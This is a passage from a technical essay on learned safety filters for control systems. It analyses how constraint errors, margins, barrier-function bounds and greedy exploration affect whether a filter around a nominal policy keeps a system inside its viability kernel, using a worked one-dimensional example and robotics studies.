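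Such a filter must distinguish between the policy's own proposals at a single state, and the learned predictors did this poorly. Bolla scored each predictor by the probability that it rates a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across all states, the five predictors that saw the proposed movement scored 0.778 to 0.864. A sixth, which saw only the state, also scored 0.864, so the high scores mostly reflected how dangerous the state was. Within a single state, the first five scored 0.551 to 0.560. The data may be part of the reason, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe movements. A constraint can therefore be accurate on average but almost uninformative about the pairs that one policy makes critical.

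### One constraint for a family of policies

If a designer wants one constraint for several policies, K must exclude the union of their critical sets and contain all their best viable actions. Each added policy can therefore narrow the choice of K but never widen it.

If every action in every state is proposed by some policy in the family, K must equal Q_V inside the kernel. A viable action is the best viable action for the policy that proposes it, so K must contain it. An unviable action is critical for the policy that proposes it, so K must exclude it. With n available actions, n policies are enough if each one always proposes a different action from the others. In the example, the outward policy alone forces K to exclude every unviable pair. No single deterministic policy can also force K to contain every viable pair.

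Grimm, Barreto and colleagues proved a parallel result about models of the environment in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if using either model to update value estimates gives the same results. Enlarging either set can only shrink the class of acceptable models, and eventually only the true model remains. Their result also shows that when the number of actions is finite, a set of that many policies can stand in for all policies.

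Researchers cannot train a filter against every possible policy, so they approximate the full set. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) want a filter that makes any control policy safe. They train it on a mixture of proposals from the current control policy, with noise added, and proposals that are pure noise. The mixture emphasises the current policy, even though the filter will then be used with a new policy trained from scratch.

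Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a filter that keeps a robot hand from dropping objects and works with only one frozen policy. They too added noise to the nominal actions during training, but leaving it out made no significant difference in simulation. Their filter outputs a correction directly and has no explicit K, so Theorem 6 does not strictly apply. Still, if a filter serves a single policy, training it on other proposed actions should matter little.

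### Other cost functions

The critical set depends on both π and J, but on J only through the order in which it ranks the actions. Distance and squared distance rank actions in the same order, so they give the same critical set. Weighting the components of an action differently can change the order and therefore the critical set.

Suppose an action has two components, x and y, the nominal action is (0, 0), and an action is viable if x + y is at least 1. If the cost J is x² + y², the best viable action is (0.5, 0.5), with a cost of 0.5. If deviations in y count four times as much, J is x² + 4y² and the best viable action is (0.8, 0.2), with a cost of 0.8. The two costs need different constraints because they make different unviable actions critical. The action (−0.8, 0) costs 0.64 under both, so it is critical only under the second. The action (0, −0.6) costs 0.36 under the first and 1.44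 under the second, so it is critical only under the first.

Designers have good reasons to choose another cost. *FAITH* (2026) points out that the smallest immediate change to an action does not maximise task reward, so a fixed nominal policy can be suboptimal after filtering. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) weights deviations by the curvature of the action-value function, so that they count for more in directions where they reduce long-term reward more. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) allows a general cost J. It states that the filter's output stays continuous if J is continuous in the state and strictly convex in the action, but omits the proof.

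Lin and Xu prove that their weights preserve safety, because the proof depends only on the constraint and not on the objective. This holds when the constraint permits only safe actions. An admissible K may permit many unviable actions, so a designer who reweights the cost has to check K again, just as after changing the policy.

### The part of the critical set that the system visits

Theorem 6 requires the right action at every state in the kernel, but a system that always starts from the same few states may never reach most of them. If π(s) = 0 and the system starts at 0.1, the filter on Q_V takes the state through 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5, where it stays, so only the critical actions at 0.4 and 0.5 matter. K could permit the critical pair s = 0.3, a = 0 without affecting this system, because the state never reaches 0.3.

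The general argument is by induction. If K contains the best viable actions and no critical ones at every state that the filter on Q_V visits from the given starting states, then both filters choose the same first action. They therefore reach the same second state, choose the same action there, and so on.

How much this saves depends on the starting states. If the system starts anywhere between 0.1 and 0.12, it passes through 0.2 to 0.24 and then 0.4 to 0.48 before it reaches 0.5. The part of the critical set it visits has an area of ∫ (4s − 1) ds from 0.4 to 0.48, or about 0.06, which is roughly a quarter of the full set's area of 0.25. If the system can start anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25, it can reach every state in the kernel and there is no saving.

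The saving is also easily lost, because a disturbance can push the system to states it would not otherwise visit. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes a filter that acts only when a perturbation pushes the state towards the boundary or when the state is already unsafe. For a nominal policy that keeps the system safe when it starts from a safe state and is undisturbed, the accuracy required depends almost entirely on the disturbances. In the example, disturbances of up to 0.1 tighten the target set to |2s + a| ≤ 0.3, and even the policy π(s) = −s then has a critical set, with an area of 0.02.

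Learned constraints also tend to be most accurate in the visited states. Eisele and colleagues note that learned value estimates are generally more accurate where the training data are dense, and they collect more data from states where the filter has failed or the task reward is high.

### What a cautious nominal policy gains and costs

The family π(s) = −ks, with k between 0 and 1, lies between doing nothing and holding the state still. Its critical set has an area of

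2 ∫ (2(2 − k)s − 1) ds from 0.5/(2 − k) to 0.5 = (1 − k)² / (2(2 − k)).

This is 0.25 for k = 0, about 0.083 for k = 0.5 and about 0.005 for k = 0.9. Even a rough correction in the right direction removes most of the critical set, so a designer with a decent but unproven controller needs to learn far less about the constraint.

A cautious nominal policy can take large actions here. The policy that always pushes towards zero at full strength has an empty critical set, because 2s − 0.5 stays inside the kernel, whereas the policy that never acts leaves half of the unviable pairs critical.

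The obvious drawback is worse performance. The policy π(s) = −s never fails inside the kernel, but it never brings the stick upright. Eisele and colleagues test their method on a cart that balances a pole and has to reach a goal at its physical limits. A policy that kept well away from those limits would never reach the goal.

Making a learned policy cautious also takes work. Chuang and colleagues considered a larger penalty for dropping the object, but they expected the trade-off to be hard to tune, and each attempt would have required about 28 to 30 hours of retraining for most objects. Training the filter took about four hours. On the real hand, over 1,200 goals with motion capture tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, and the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead trains the task policy with the filter in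 place, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides, and treats using the same filter after training as critical.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a nominal controller that always brings the system to its target can, once filtered, bring it to rest somewhere else or leave it in a cycle. To avoid this, they optimise the controller and the filter's weights together. Each optimisation step changes both π and J, and so moves the critical set. Their barrier function keeps the system safe throughout, but a constraint that was merely admissible for the first controller might not.

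The more cautious the nominal policy, the less useful its constraint is for other policies. For π(s) = −s, even a constraint that permits every action is admissible, so a designer who starts with this policy can skip learning the constraint. The designer will then have no learned constraint to start from when a less cautious policy replaces it.

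## What each kind of error costs

A learned constraint K will almost never satisfy Theorem 6 exactly, so it matters how much harm each kind of error does. K can permit an unviable action (a false permission) or forbid a viable one (a false prohibition). The effect of a false permission depends on whether the action is in the critical set, so there are three kinds of error. The calculations for the example s' = 2s + a are again unpublished.

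### The three errors at one state

With π(s) = 0 and s = 0.4, the viable actions run from −0.5 to −0.3, and the critical ones from just above −0.3 to 0.3. The filter's behaviour depends on K as follows:

| Actions that K permits at s = 0.4 | Error | Filter's action | Next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.3 | none | −0.3 | 0.5 | safe |
| −0.5 to −0.29 | false permission, critical | −0.29 | 0.51 | failure is unavoidable |
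| −0.5 to −0.3, and 0.35 | false permission, not critical | −0.3 | 0.5 | no effect |
| −0.5 to −0.31 | false prohibition | −0.31 | 0.49 | safe, but the correction is 0.01 too strong |
| −0.5 to −0.36, and 0.35 | both of the previous two kinds | 0.35 | 1.15 | immediate failure |

The last row shows that two errors that are harmless on their own can be fatal in combination. Once K excludes every action between −0.36 and −0.3, the closest permitted action is 0.35, so the filter selects it. A designer who accepts some false prohibitions therefore has to exclude slightly more than the critical set.

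False prohibitions are also dangerous if they leave a state with no permitted action. The filter then has no solution, and applying the nominal action instead can lead to failure. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists this as an open problem for barrier-function filters, which can have no solution near the constraint boundary. A common remedy lets the filter violate the constraint for a penalty, but according to the review, designers set that penalty ad hoc and the remedy can hide systematic errors in the model.

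Most false prohibitions have little or no effect, because the filter would not have chosen the forbidden action anyway. In an experiment by Massiani and colleagues on a toy spaceship with one state variable, the learned constraint left out 43% of the viable set, but the filter's actions differed from the best viable ones by 2% of the action range on average and 10% at most.

### How quickly a critical error leads to failure

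Permitting −0.29 instead of −0.3 is a small error, but it takes the state to 0.51. Even with the strongest correction at every step after that, the state rises through 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.82 to 1.14, which is a failure.

An excess e over the kernel's edge doubles at each step even under the strongest correction, so after n steps it is 2ⁿe. The system fails once the excess passes 0.5, so the number of steps to failure is the smallest whole number above log₂(0.5/e). For e = 0.01, the logarithm is about 5.6 and the system fails at the sixth step. If the error is a thousand times smaller, it fails at the sixteenth. Greater accuracy delays failure but does not prevent it, and each halving of the error adds only one step.

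Even these counts are optimistic, because they are based on the strongest correction, and Theorem 6 puts no requirement on K outside the kernel. If the filter lets the nominal action 0 through there, the state goes from 0.51 straight to 1.02.

Now suppose K makes the same small error everywhere and permits all actions with |2s + a| ≤ 0.51. Under π(s) = 0, every starting state except zero then leads to failure. The nominal policy doubles the state until the filter has to intervene. The filter intervenes as little as K allows, which takes the state to 0.51, where K permits none of the available actions.

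### What a margin costs

A designer can avoid critical errors by deliberately making false prohibitions. With a margin m, the constraint becomes |2s + a| ≤ 0.5 − m. The filter then keeps the state within 0.5 − m of zero instead of 0.5, and the margin changes the filter's action at any state by at most m. From s = 0.1 with π(s) = 0 and m = 0.03, the state moves through 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.47 and stays there. The filter holds it with an action of −0.47, which leaves a reserve of 0.03.

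The margin m has to be at least three times the largest learning error. Suppose the learned estimate of |2s + a| is off by up to Δ in either direction. The filter may then let the state reach 0.5 − m + Δ. If m is at least Δ, this state is inside the kernel, which rules out false permissions, but K might still forbid every action there. The strongest correction from that state leads to 0.5 − 2m + 2Δ, which the filter may estimate as 0.5 − 2m + 3Δ. The filter is certain to permit the correction only if this estimate is at most 0.5 − m, so m has to be at least 3Δ.

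For Δ = 0.01, a margin of 0.03 keeps the state within 0.48, and the filter's corrections are at most 0.04 too strong. The margin lets the designer work with a bound on the error instead of an exact boundary, in exchange for a small, known loss of freedom.

### Error bounds for state-action barrier functions

He, Shi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this argument in *State-action control barrier functions*. Their barrier function q(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the filter permits pairs with q ≤ 0. The function comes with a set of safe states, each of which has a permitted action, and every permitted action from these states leads to a state in the set. Within the set, the permitted pairs therefore form a control constraint.

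To train a network q̂ to approximate q, He and colleagues compute q at sampled pairs from known dynamics and minimise the mean squared error. Their guarantees assume that q̂ is within Δ of q for every action and every state in a region that contains the safe set. What follows depends on the margin:

- With no margin, the system exceeds the failure limit by at most Δ, provided that the filter always finds a permitted action.
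- If training uses a failure limit tightened by at least Δ, the system never exceeds the original limit, with the same proviso.
- If every safe state has an action with q ≤ −λ, where λ is at least 2Δ, and the filter permits only pairs with q̂ ≤ −λ + Δ, the filter always finds a permitted action and the system never fails.

The proviso in the first two results is strong. In the example, an error of 0.01 left the filter with no permitted action. The third result removes the proviso. The proof uses an action with q ≤ −λ, which each safe state has. The learned value of that action is at most −λ + Δ, so the filter permits it. Any action the filter permits has a true value of at most −λ + 2Δ, which is zero or less, so the next state is also safe. In the example, setting λ = 2Δ in this result gives the limit 0.5 − 3Δ found above.

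The assumption bounds the error in q̂ everywhere, but the proof needs much less. At each state, q̂ must not be too high at one clearly safe action or too low at the action the filter picks. For a filter around one nominal policy, errors of any size at other actions are harmless. Bounding the error everywhere allows the same filter to work with any policy.

He and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, with two state variables and three nominal policies. They chose 551 starting states close to the edge of the safe set. The table shows the share from which the pendulum stayed within its limits for 50 steps, using a q̂ that is quadratic in the action:

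| Filter | Imitation of model-predictive control | Approximate dynamic programming | Linear-quadratic regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 37% | 57% |
| Learned, no margin | 70% | 47% | 66% |
| Learned, tightened failure limit | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Learned, λ condition | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a margin, the learned filter achieved little. An unrestricted neural network with the λ condition reached only 92% to 97%. He et al. attribute the shortfall to the solver, which sometimes missed the best permitted action because the problem was no longer convex.

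A barrier function of the state alone can judge an action only by predicting the next state, whereas q judges the pair directly. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, use this to build filters without a model of the dynamics. One of their methods learns from recorded transitions and an expert controller that is safe from some starting states. It trains q̂ together with a function B of the state, and assumes two inequalities throughout the learned safe set:

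q̂(s, expert's action) ≤ βB(s) + Δ, and B(s') ≤ q̂(s, a) + Δ for every action a.

The designer chooses β below 1, and a smaller β requires the expert to move away from the edge faster. The safe set consists of the states with B(s) ≤ 2Δ/(1 − β). The theorem also requires that this set is not empty and that B exceeds the function defining the failure limit by at least 2Δ/(1 − β). The filter permits pairs with q̂ ≤ Δ(1 + β)/(1 − β). This threshold is above zero, so the filter is looser than one with no allowance for error, and the tighter failure limit compensates for this looseness. The first inequality ensures that the filter always permits the expert's action, and the second ensures that every permitted action leads back into the safe set.

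Under these inequalities, the guarantee still holds if q̂ is far too high at an action other than the expert's, but the filter forbids that action needlessly. If q̂ is too low by more than Δ at any action, the guarantee no longer holds.

The required margin rises from about 2.2Δ at β = 0.1 to 20Δ at β = 0.9. He and colleagues also learn q̂ by reinforcement learning, which corresponds to β = 1. In that case no finite margin is enough and the learning error may be unbounded, so that version has no guarantee.

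The test system was a simulated vehicle with four state variables, moving among four obstacles. With β = 0.1, the conditions held at all training samples for Δ = 0.083. This requires a margin of 0.184, and the test had used 0.2. Between the samples, the guarantee relies on a statistical argument, so it holds with high probability, not certainty.

### A bound on needless intervention

Safety guarantees don't limit how often a filter intervenes unnecessarily. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) bounds this for a filter that searches for a safe continuation while the system runs. At each step, the filter predicts the state the nominal action would lead to and samples N sequences of later actions from there. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter allows the nominal action and stores the safest sequence. Otherwise, it follows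 the sequence it stored earlier.

This design assumes exact knowledge of the dynamics and of some set of states in which the system can stay safe forever, such as standing still. The system stays safe if every sampled sequence ends in that set and the filter does not have to intervene at the first step. The filter never makes a false permission, because it accepts an action only after finding a safe way to continue. It makes a false prohibition when safe sequences exist but it samples none of them.

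Park and colleagues prove that if N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1) and the filter intervenes, then with confidence 1 − β the chance that a new sample would be safe is at most ε. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N must be at least 757. A simpler argument gives a smaller bound. If more than a tenth of sequences were safe, the probability that N independent samples would all miss them would be below 0.9ᴺ, which falls below 10⁻¹⁶ at N = 350.

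The bound applies to the sampling distribution and does not establish whether a safe sequence exists. If only one sequence in a thousand is safe, a set of 757 samples will contain no safe sequence 47% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore say that their guarantee is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

In their test with a simulated robot among obstacles, the number of grid positions at which the filter intervened depended more on how the samples were distributed than on how many there were. Sampling around several distinct manoeuvres gave 4,672 interventions with 757 samples and 4,549 with ten times as many. Sampling around a single manoeuvre gave 5,730 with 757 samples, and in one run the robot got stuck. In a second test, with five vehicles at an intersection, the nominal policy alone caused 15 collisions in 100 cases, and the filter prevented all of them. The filter intervened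 in 38 cases, including 23 in which the nominal policy alone would not have caused a collision.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Inside the kernel, the constraint |2s + a| ≤ 0.51 misclassifies just under 1% of state-action pairs, but with π(s) = 0 its filter fails from every starting state except zero. The enlarged set that was admissible for the same policy gives an exactly correct filter, even though it misclassifies nearly 25% of pairs.

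Accuracy can mislead this badly because a filter depends most on its constraint near the learned boundary. When it has to correct an action, it picks the permitted action closest to the nominal one, which lies on that boundary. If the constraint wrongly permits unsafe actions there, the filter will tend to choose them. The system's state also tends to stay near the boundary. The filter in the example holds the state at 0.5, which a test that draws states uniformly from the kernel will almost never include.

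A low mean squared error does not guarantee safety either. If q̂ is wrong by 0.1 on 1% of pairs and perfect elsewhere, its mean squared error is only 0.0001. The theorem of He and colleagues still requires Δ = 0.1 and therefore λ = 0.2, which shrinks the safe states in the example from 0.5 to 0.3. In their vehicle experiments, a filter built on a vehicle model with a mean squared error of 0.00024 kept only 79% to 89% of 141 starts safe, depending on the nominal policy. He and colleagues think errors in the model and in the barrier function probably compounded each other. The q̂ learned by reinforcement learning, which has no guarantee, kept 96% to 100% of starts safe.

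Separating the two errors helps but does not solve the problem. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a false-safe rate, the share of supposedly safe states from which the system leaves the permitted region, and a false-unsafe rate for the reverse. It measures both in runs that follow the learned barrier's own policy, not a nominal policy that pushes towards the edge. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) raises the threshold of a learned safety value until, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen share of the accepted states is unsafe. The higher threshold acts as a margin, but the filter could steer the system to exactly the unsafe states that remain.

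One response is to collect more training data near the boundary. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, did this for a racing car with eight state variables. They computed trajectories that only just stay on the track and drew 60% of the training samples from around them. For comparison, they trained other networks with the same share drawn uniformly along the edge of the track, which is not the edge of the viability kernel. After a short training run, the new samples reduced the failure rate of a two-layer network from 66% to 30%, and that of a three-layer network from 50% to 45%. The gap narrowed with longer training. In the case they plotted, the uniform samples produced a safe set that was too large, so it included unsafe states.

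Another response is to measure errors on the states that the filtered system visits. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, note that a filter leads the system to states that were rare in the training data, where the learned safety values are less reliable. Their filter compares each predicted value with the one it computes after the next observation, and requires a larger margin when its predictions have overestimated safety too often. In the long run, its lower bound on the next safety value is wrong on at most a chosen share of steps.

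In a simulated driving task with camera images, using a target share of 10% instead of a fixed threshold reduced the number of steps with an unsafe learned value from 140 to 20 per thousand, but it also reduced the average number of goals reached from 1.16 to 0.80. These safety values come from the learned function itself, so they are not direct counts of collisions. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft. It suits systems that can recover from an occasional mistake, but not the example, where even one step past 0.5 is unacceptable.

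## Learning the constraint by following the nominal policy

A filter can also collect its own training data. Massiani and colleagues propose filtering the nominal policy with the current estimate of the constraint and updating the estimate after every step. The samples then come from the states the filtered system visits and the filter's actions there. They argue that this is enough to learn an admissible constraint without separate exploration. Their experiments use a learner that Heim and colleagues developed in 2019 to find the entire viable set.

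### The safety measure

Heim and colleagues measure safety with a number instead of labeling each state-action pair viable or unviable, because a label does not show when the system is approaching the edge of the kernel. Their safety measure Λ(s) is the quantity of viable actions at state s, a count for discrete actions and a length, area or volume for continuous ones. The measure of a pair, Λ_Q(s, a), is the measure of the state it leads to, Λ(s'). A viable pair leads to a state that still has viable actions, so they recover the viable set as all pairs with Λ_Q > 0.

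In the example s' = 2s + a, the measure inside the kernel is 1 − 2|s|, which falls from 1 at s = 0 to 0 at the kernel's edge.

When actions are continuous, the rule Λ_Q > 0 excludes the edge of the viable set. The pair (0.4, −0.3) leads to 0.5, where the only viable action is −0.5. A single action has no length, so the pair gets a measure of zero and the rule classifies it as unviable. But −0.3 is the best viable action at 0.4 when the nominal action is 0. So even a perfectly learned measure would give a constraint that narrowly fails to meet the conditions of Theorem 6. In practice, the errors of a learned measure are much larger than this.

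A designer who wants more than bare viability can permit only pairs whose measure exceeds some level λ. Heim and colleagues state that a system can then stay above that level indefinitely. This is true in the example, where the action a = −s keeps the state and its measure constant, but not in every system. If state A has two viable actions that both lead to state B, and B has only one viable action, then A has a measure of 2 but the next state has a measure of only 1. With λ = 1, a permitted action can lead to A, where the constraint permits no action.

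### How the learner updates its estimate

The learner has no model of the dynamics and does not know the failure set in advance. After each action, it observes the next state and whether the system has failed. It then updates its estimate for the pair it has just tried:

Λ̂_Q(s, a) = 0 if s' is a failure, and Λ̂(s') otherwise.

The hats mark estimates. Only failures provide a true value. Every other update copies the learner's current estimate for the next state, so correct values spread backwards from the failures. For example, the pair (0.4, 0) leads to 0.8, where failure is unavoidable but has not happened yet. At first the learner may classify some actions at 0.8 as viable, and it then gives (0.4, 0) a positive value. Once failures have reduced the estimate at 0.8 to zero, the next sample of (0.4, 0) also returns zero.

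Heim and colleagues prove that the estimates for all unviable state-action pairs converge to zero if there are finitely many states and actions and the learner samples all pairs at random indefinitely. Outside the kernel, a system can never return to a state it has already visited, because it could then repeat the loop forever and would be viable. Each state there therefore has a maximum survival time. The learner first gets the right value for states from which the system can survive only one step, then two, and so on.

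The proof does not cover the viable pairs, but the result extends to them if the initial estimates are at least as high as the true values. A viable pair always leads to a state with a viable action, so its estimate never falls to zero. Once the estimates for all unviable pairs reach zero, the learner counts exactly the viable actions at each state. With low initial estimates, the method can fail completely. If they are all zero, every sample returns zero and the estimates never change.

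For continuous systems, Heim and colleagues model the measure with a Gaussian process, which infers the value of an untried pair from nearby samples. Its prediction for each pair is a normal distribution, and they treat the part below zero as the probability that the pair is unviable. From these predictions, the learner forms two sets:

- The optimistic set contains pairs with a high enough probability that Λ_Q > 0. The learner uses it to calculate Λ̂(s') in the update.
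- The cautious set contains pairs with a high enough probability that Λ_Q > λ, for a chosen λ. The learner uses it to choose actions.

Suppose the prediction for a pair has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The measure then has an 84% probability of being positive and a 69% probability of being above 0.1. If λ is 0.1 and both sets require a probability of 75%, the pair is in the optimistic set but not in the cautious one. The learner counts the pair as viable when evaluating pairs that lead to its state, but does not try it. The optimistic set keeps mistaken zeros from spreading, and the cautious set reduces failures.

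The agent takes the cautious action with the highest variance, which is the one whose prediction is least certain. If no action at the current state is in the cautious set, the agent takes the one most likely to belong to it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that using this probabilistic model removes the guarantee of convergence to the true measure.

### The 2019 tests

Heim and colleagues first tested the learner on a continuous version of their toy spaceship, with its vertical position as the only state variable. The spaceship can change its thrust only once per second. They deliberately gave the learner a poor starting point, with most of the initial optimistic set outside the true viable set. After 250 samples, the estimate had nearly converged to the true set, and 8% of the samples had ended in failure.

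The second test used a standard model of running, a point mass on a springy leg. Once per stride, at the highest point of the flight, the agent chooses the angle at which the leg will land. The state is the share of the runner's energy that is potential energy. Falling and reversing direction both count as failures. The learner started from a small safe region around a known gait, with smoothness settings taken from a simulation whose spring was 20% too soft. After 500 samples, it had found a conservative set that covered nearly all of the viable set, again with 8% failures.

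Most of these failures happened along one edge of the viable set, beyond which the pairs are physically impossible, such as strides that start underground. The measure jumps to zero there, but the model assumes that it changes smoothly. At the other edges, the measure shrinks gradually, so the learner needed few or no failures to estimate where it would reach zero.

Both systems were small enough for Heim and colleagues to compute the true sets by brute force, which they say made it easy to choose reasonable parameters for the model. An engineer with a new robot would not have the true sets as a guide. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for systems whose failures are costly but not critical, such as soft robots and small legged robots.

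### Greedy exploration

Massiani and colleagues keep the Gaussian process and change how the agent chooses its actions. Given the current constraint estimate K̂, the agent in state s takes OPT(K̂)(s), the permitted action nearest to the nominal one. If K̂ permits no action there, the agent may do anything, and they suggest following π. They call this exploration greedy because the agent always takes the action that looks best under K̂ and never chooses one for the information it would provide.

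They tested two nominal policies on the spaceship, each for 20 episodes of at most ten steps. Each episode started at a random state for which K̂ permitted some action and ended early if the spaceship crashed. They readjusted the parameters of the Gaussian process after ten episodes and again after twenty.

The first nominal policy was a = 0.7 − 0.3s, and K̂ began as a cautious estimate. The agent collected 196 samples and crashed in four episodes, the last of which was episode 15. Those four episodes lasted nine steps on average. The final filter kept the spaceship safe when it started from nearly any state in the kernel. The filter's average error was the 2% mentioned earlier, even though K̂ missed 43% of the viable set. The samples had accumulated near the best viable actions, where Theorem 6 requires accuracy.

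The second nominal policy chose actions uniformly at random from the whole range, so the learner had to find the entire viable set. With almost the same amount of data, 197 samples, it found all but 9% of the set.

These results show that greedy exploration can work on a system with one state variable and one action. They don't show that it needs fewer samples or causes fewer failures than exploration by variance, because Massiani and colleagues did not compare the two on the same system. The crash rate was 2% (4 of 196 samples), compared with 8% in the 2019 test, but that test started from a deliberately bad estimate and limited the thrust to 0.5 instead of 0.8.

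The two papers also print the spaceship's equation of motion with opposite signs. In the 2019 version, s grows as the spaceship falls, and it crashes at s = 2. In the 2021 version, thrust increases s. Taken literally, the 2021 equation keeps the spaceship between 0 and 2 under the first nominal policy without any filter, so the critical set would be empty, but the paper plots a non-empty one. *Learning on Safe Value Functions* (Tseng, 2021), a student report based on a modified version of the published code, describes s as the height above the ground, with stronger gravity lower down. The 2019 equation matches this description if the height is 2 − s, because its s is measured downwards and the ground is at s = 2. Anyone repeating the experiments should take the dynamics from the published code.

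### How greedy exploration corrects false permissions

Massiani and colleagues say that greedy exploration keeps visiting the critical set until the learner has excluded it. They reason that the filter prefers any critical action K̂ still permits to the best viable one, so the agent will try that action and eventually crash. They don't prove that the learner then converges, but there is a short argument for finite, deterministic systems.

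Suppose K̂ initially permits every viable pair, and the learner forbids a pair only when it leads to failure or to a state with no permitted action. The learner then never forbids a viable pair, because such a pair leads to a state with a viable action, which K̂ still permits. If an episode starts in a state with a permitted action and ends in failure, the last permitted action led either to failure or to a state where K̂ permitted nothing, so the learner forbids that pair. Each such failure removes at least one unviable pair, so the number of these failures cannot exceed the number of unviable pairs.

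If episodes are long enough for an unavoidable failure to happen, the filter selects only viable actions once the failures have stopped. Since K̂ permits all viable actions, the filter selects the nearest viable one. Greedy exploration therefore finds the right filter for every state that the agent keeps visiting.

The agent can still fail many times. Suppose that the state and the action in the example s' = 2s + a come in steps of 0.1, K̂ permits everything at first, π(s) = 0 and each episode starts at 0.3. The pair (0.3, 0) leads to 0.6, from which failure is unavoidable. To forbid this pair, the learner first has to forbid all 11 actions at 0.6. Four of these lead to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the learner has to forbid all 11 actions at each of those states too. The learner forbids exactly one pair after each failure, so the agent fails 55 times before the learner can forbid (0.3, 0),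 and a 56th time when it does.

A table that stores each state-action pair separately learns the constraint slowly because a failure at one pair provides no information about its neighbours. After a failure, the Gaussian process also lowers its estimates for nearby states and actions, which helps explain how the spaceship could learn from only four crashes. But a learner that generalises can also forbid viable pairs by mistake, and the argument above does not apply to it.

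### Why false prohibitions can persist

A greedy agent never takes a forbidden action at a state where K̂ permits another one. If K̂ wrongly forbids −0.1 at s = 0.3 but permits −0.2, a filter around π(s) = 0 returns −0.2 on every visit. The agent stays safe and keeps collecting evidence that −0.2 is viable, but it never tries −0.1, the best viable action. If each state-action pair has a separate label, evidence about −0.2 doesn't change the label for −0.1, so the mistake is permanent.

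Making the nominal policy random does not solve this. When the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one, so the agent samples the edge of K̂ and nothing beyond it. In both spaceship experiments, K̂ started out cautious and grew. Except at states where K̂ permitted nothing, this growth must have come from the Gaussian process, which raised its estimates for untried state-action pairs after successful trials nearby.

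The safety measure makes this possible because it shows how far away the edge is. Suppose K̂ permits the pairs with |2s + a| ≤ 0.4, whereas the true limit is 0.5. With π(s) = 0, an agent that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.2 and then to 0.4. At these two states, the actions K̂ permits span lengths of 0.5 and 0.1, which the learner uses as labels. A straight line through them reaches zero at 0.45. A model that extends this line will therefore permit next states up to 0.45, although the agent has not gone beyond 0.4. The next round raises the limit to 0.475, and each further round halves the remaining gap. Labels that recorded only that both steps were safe would not be enough to locate the edge.

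A Gaussian process will not extend a line like this very far. Away from its samples, its predictions return to its starting values, which a cautious designer sets low. How far K̂ grows therefore depends on these values and on the length scale, the distance over which the measure is assumed to stay similar. If the model extends the line too far, K̂ permits a critical pair and the agent discovers the mistake by failing, but the agent can't tell from the data if the model hasn't extended it far enough.

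Theorem 6 defines which constraints are good enough, but it does not guarantee that a greedy learner reaches one. Massiani and colleagues conclude that off-policy exploration is unnecessary. This is justified for false permissions, but for false prohibitions it depends on how well the model generalises. In the first spaceship experiment, the model generalised well enough to bring the average error down to 2% of the action range.

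GoOSE, the method from *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, addresses false prohibitions by testing safe decisions that are informative about a suggestion it cannot yet classify. A greedy filter replaces the suggestion without running such tests. Adding them would correct some false prohibitions without failures, but the agent would then take some actions to gain information, which greedy exploration is meant to avoid.

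Data collected by following one policy can also miss pairs that matter for the next one. Tseng trained a neural network to recognise viable pairs for a cart that balances a pole, using data from a policy that only had to avoid failure. With the learned set as a constraint, the failure rate while learning a new task was about 3%, compared with 70% for learning from scratch. The remaining failures began when the new task made the cart accelerate to the right, into pairs that the first policy had seldom or never visited. Tseng also found that the exploration built into the training algorithm did not cover the higher-dimensional space well enough.

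### When the estimate permits no action

A greedy agent tries forbidden actions only when K̂ forbids every action at a state, which is when the rule "anything" applies. The learner can therefore correct a large error in K̂ but keep a smaller one. If K̂ wrongly forbids everything at s = 0.1, an agent that follows π(s) = 0 takes the action 0, reaches 0.2 and finds permitted actions there, so the learner corrects its mistake. If K̂ instead permits only −0.5 at s = 0.1, the agent takes −0.5 every time and the learner never finds out that 0 is viable.

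Following π is also risky, because there may be no safe action, as K̂ indicates, or K̂ may wrongly exclude a viable action that differs from the nominal one. At s = 0.5, for instance, only −0.5 is viable, and the nominal action 0 leads to 1. The 2019 rule of taking the action most likely to be safe would probably do better there, but it provides less information about the nominal policy. Tseng avoids the real trial by recording the proposed action, without executing it, as if it had led to the nearest failure state. This prevents a crash, but when the action was viable, it records a false failure and reinforces the error in K̂.

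In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in filters built from a learned model and bounds on its error. If the model is too uncertain, no action satisfies the filter's condition. They note that most methods assume a safe backup controller for such cases. Their method instead collects more data while the system is running, using a Gaussian process to choose which input to try next.

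### Learning the viable set of a linear system from failures

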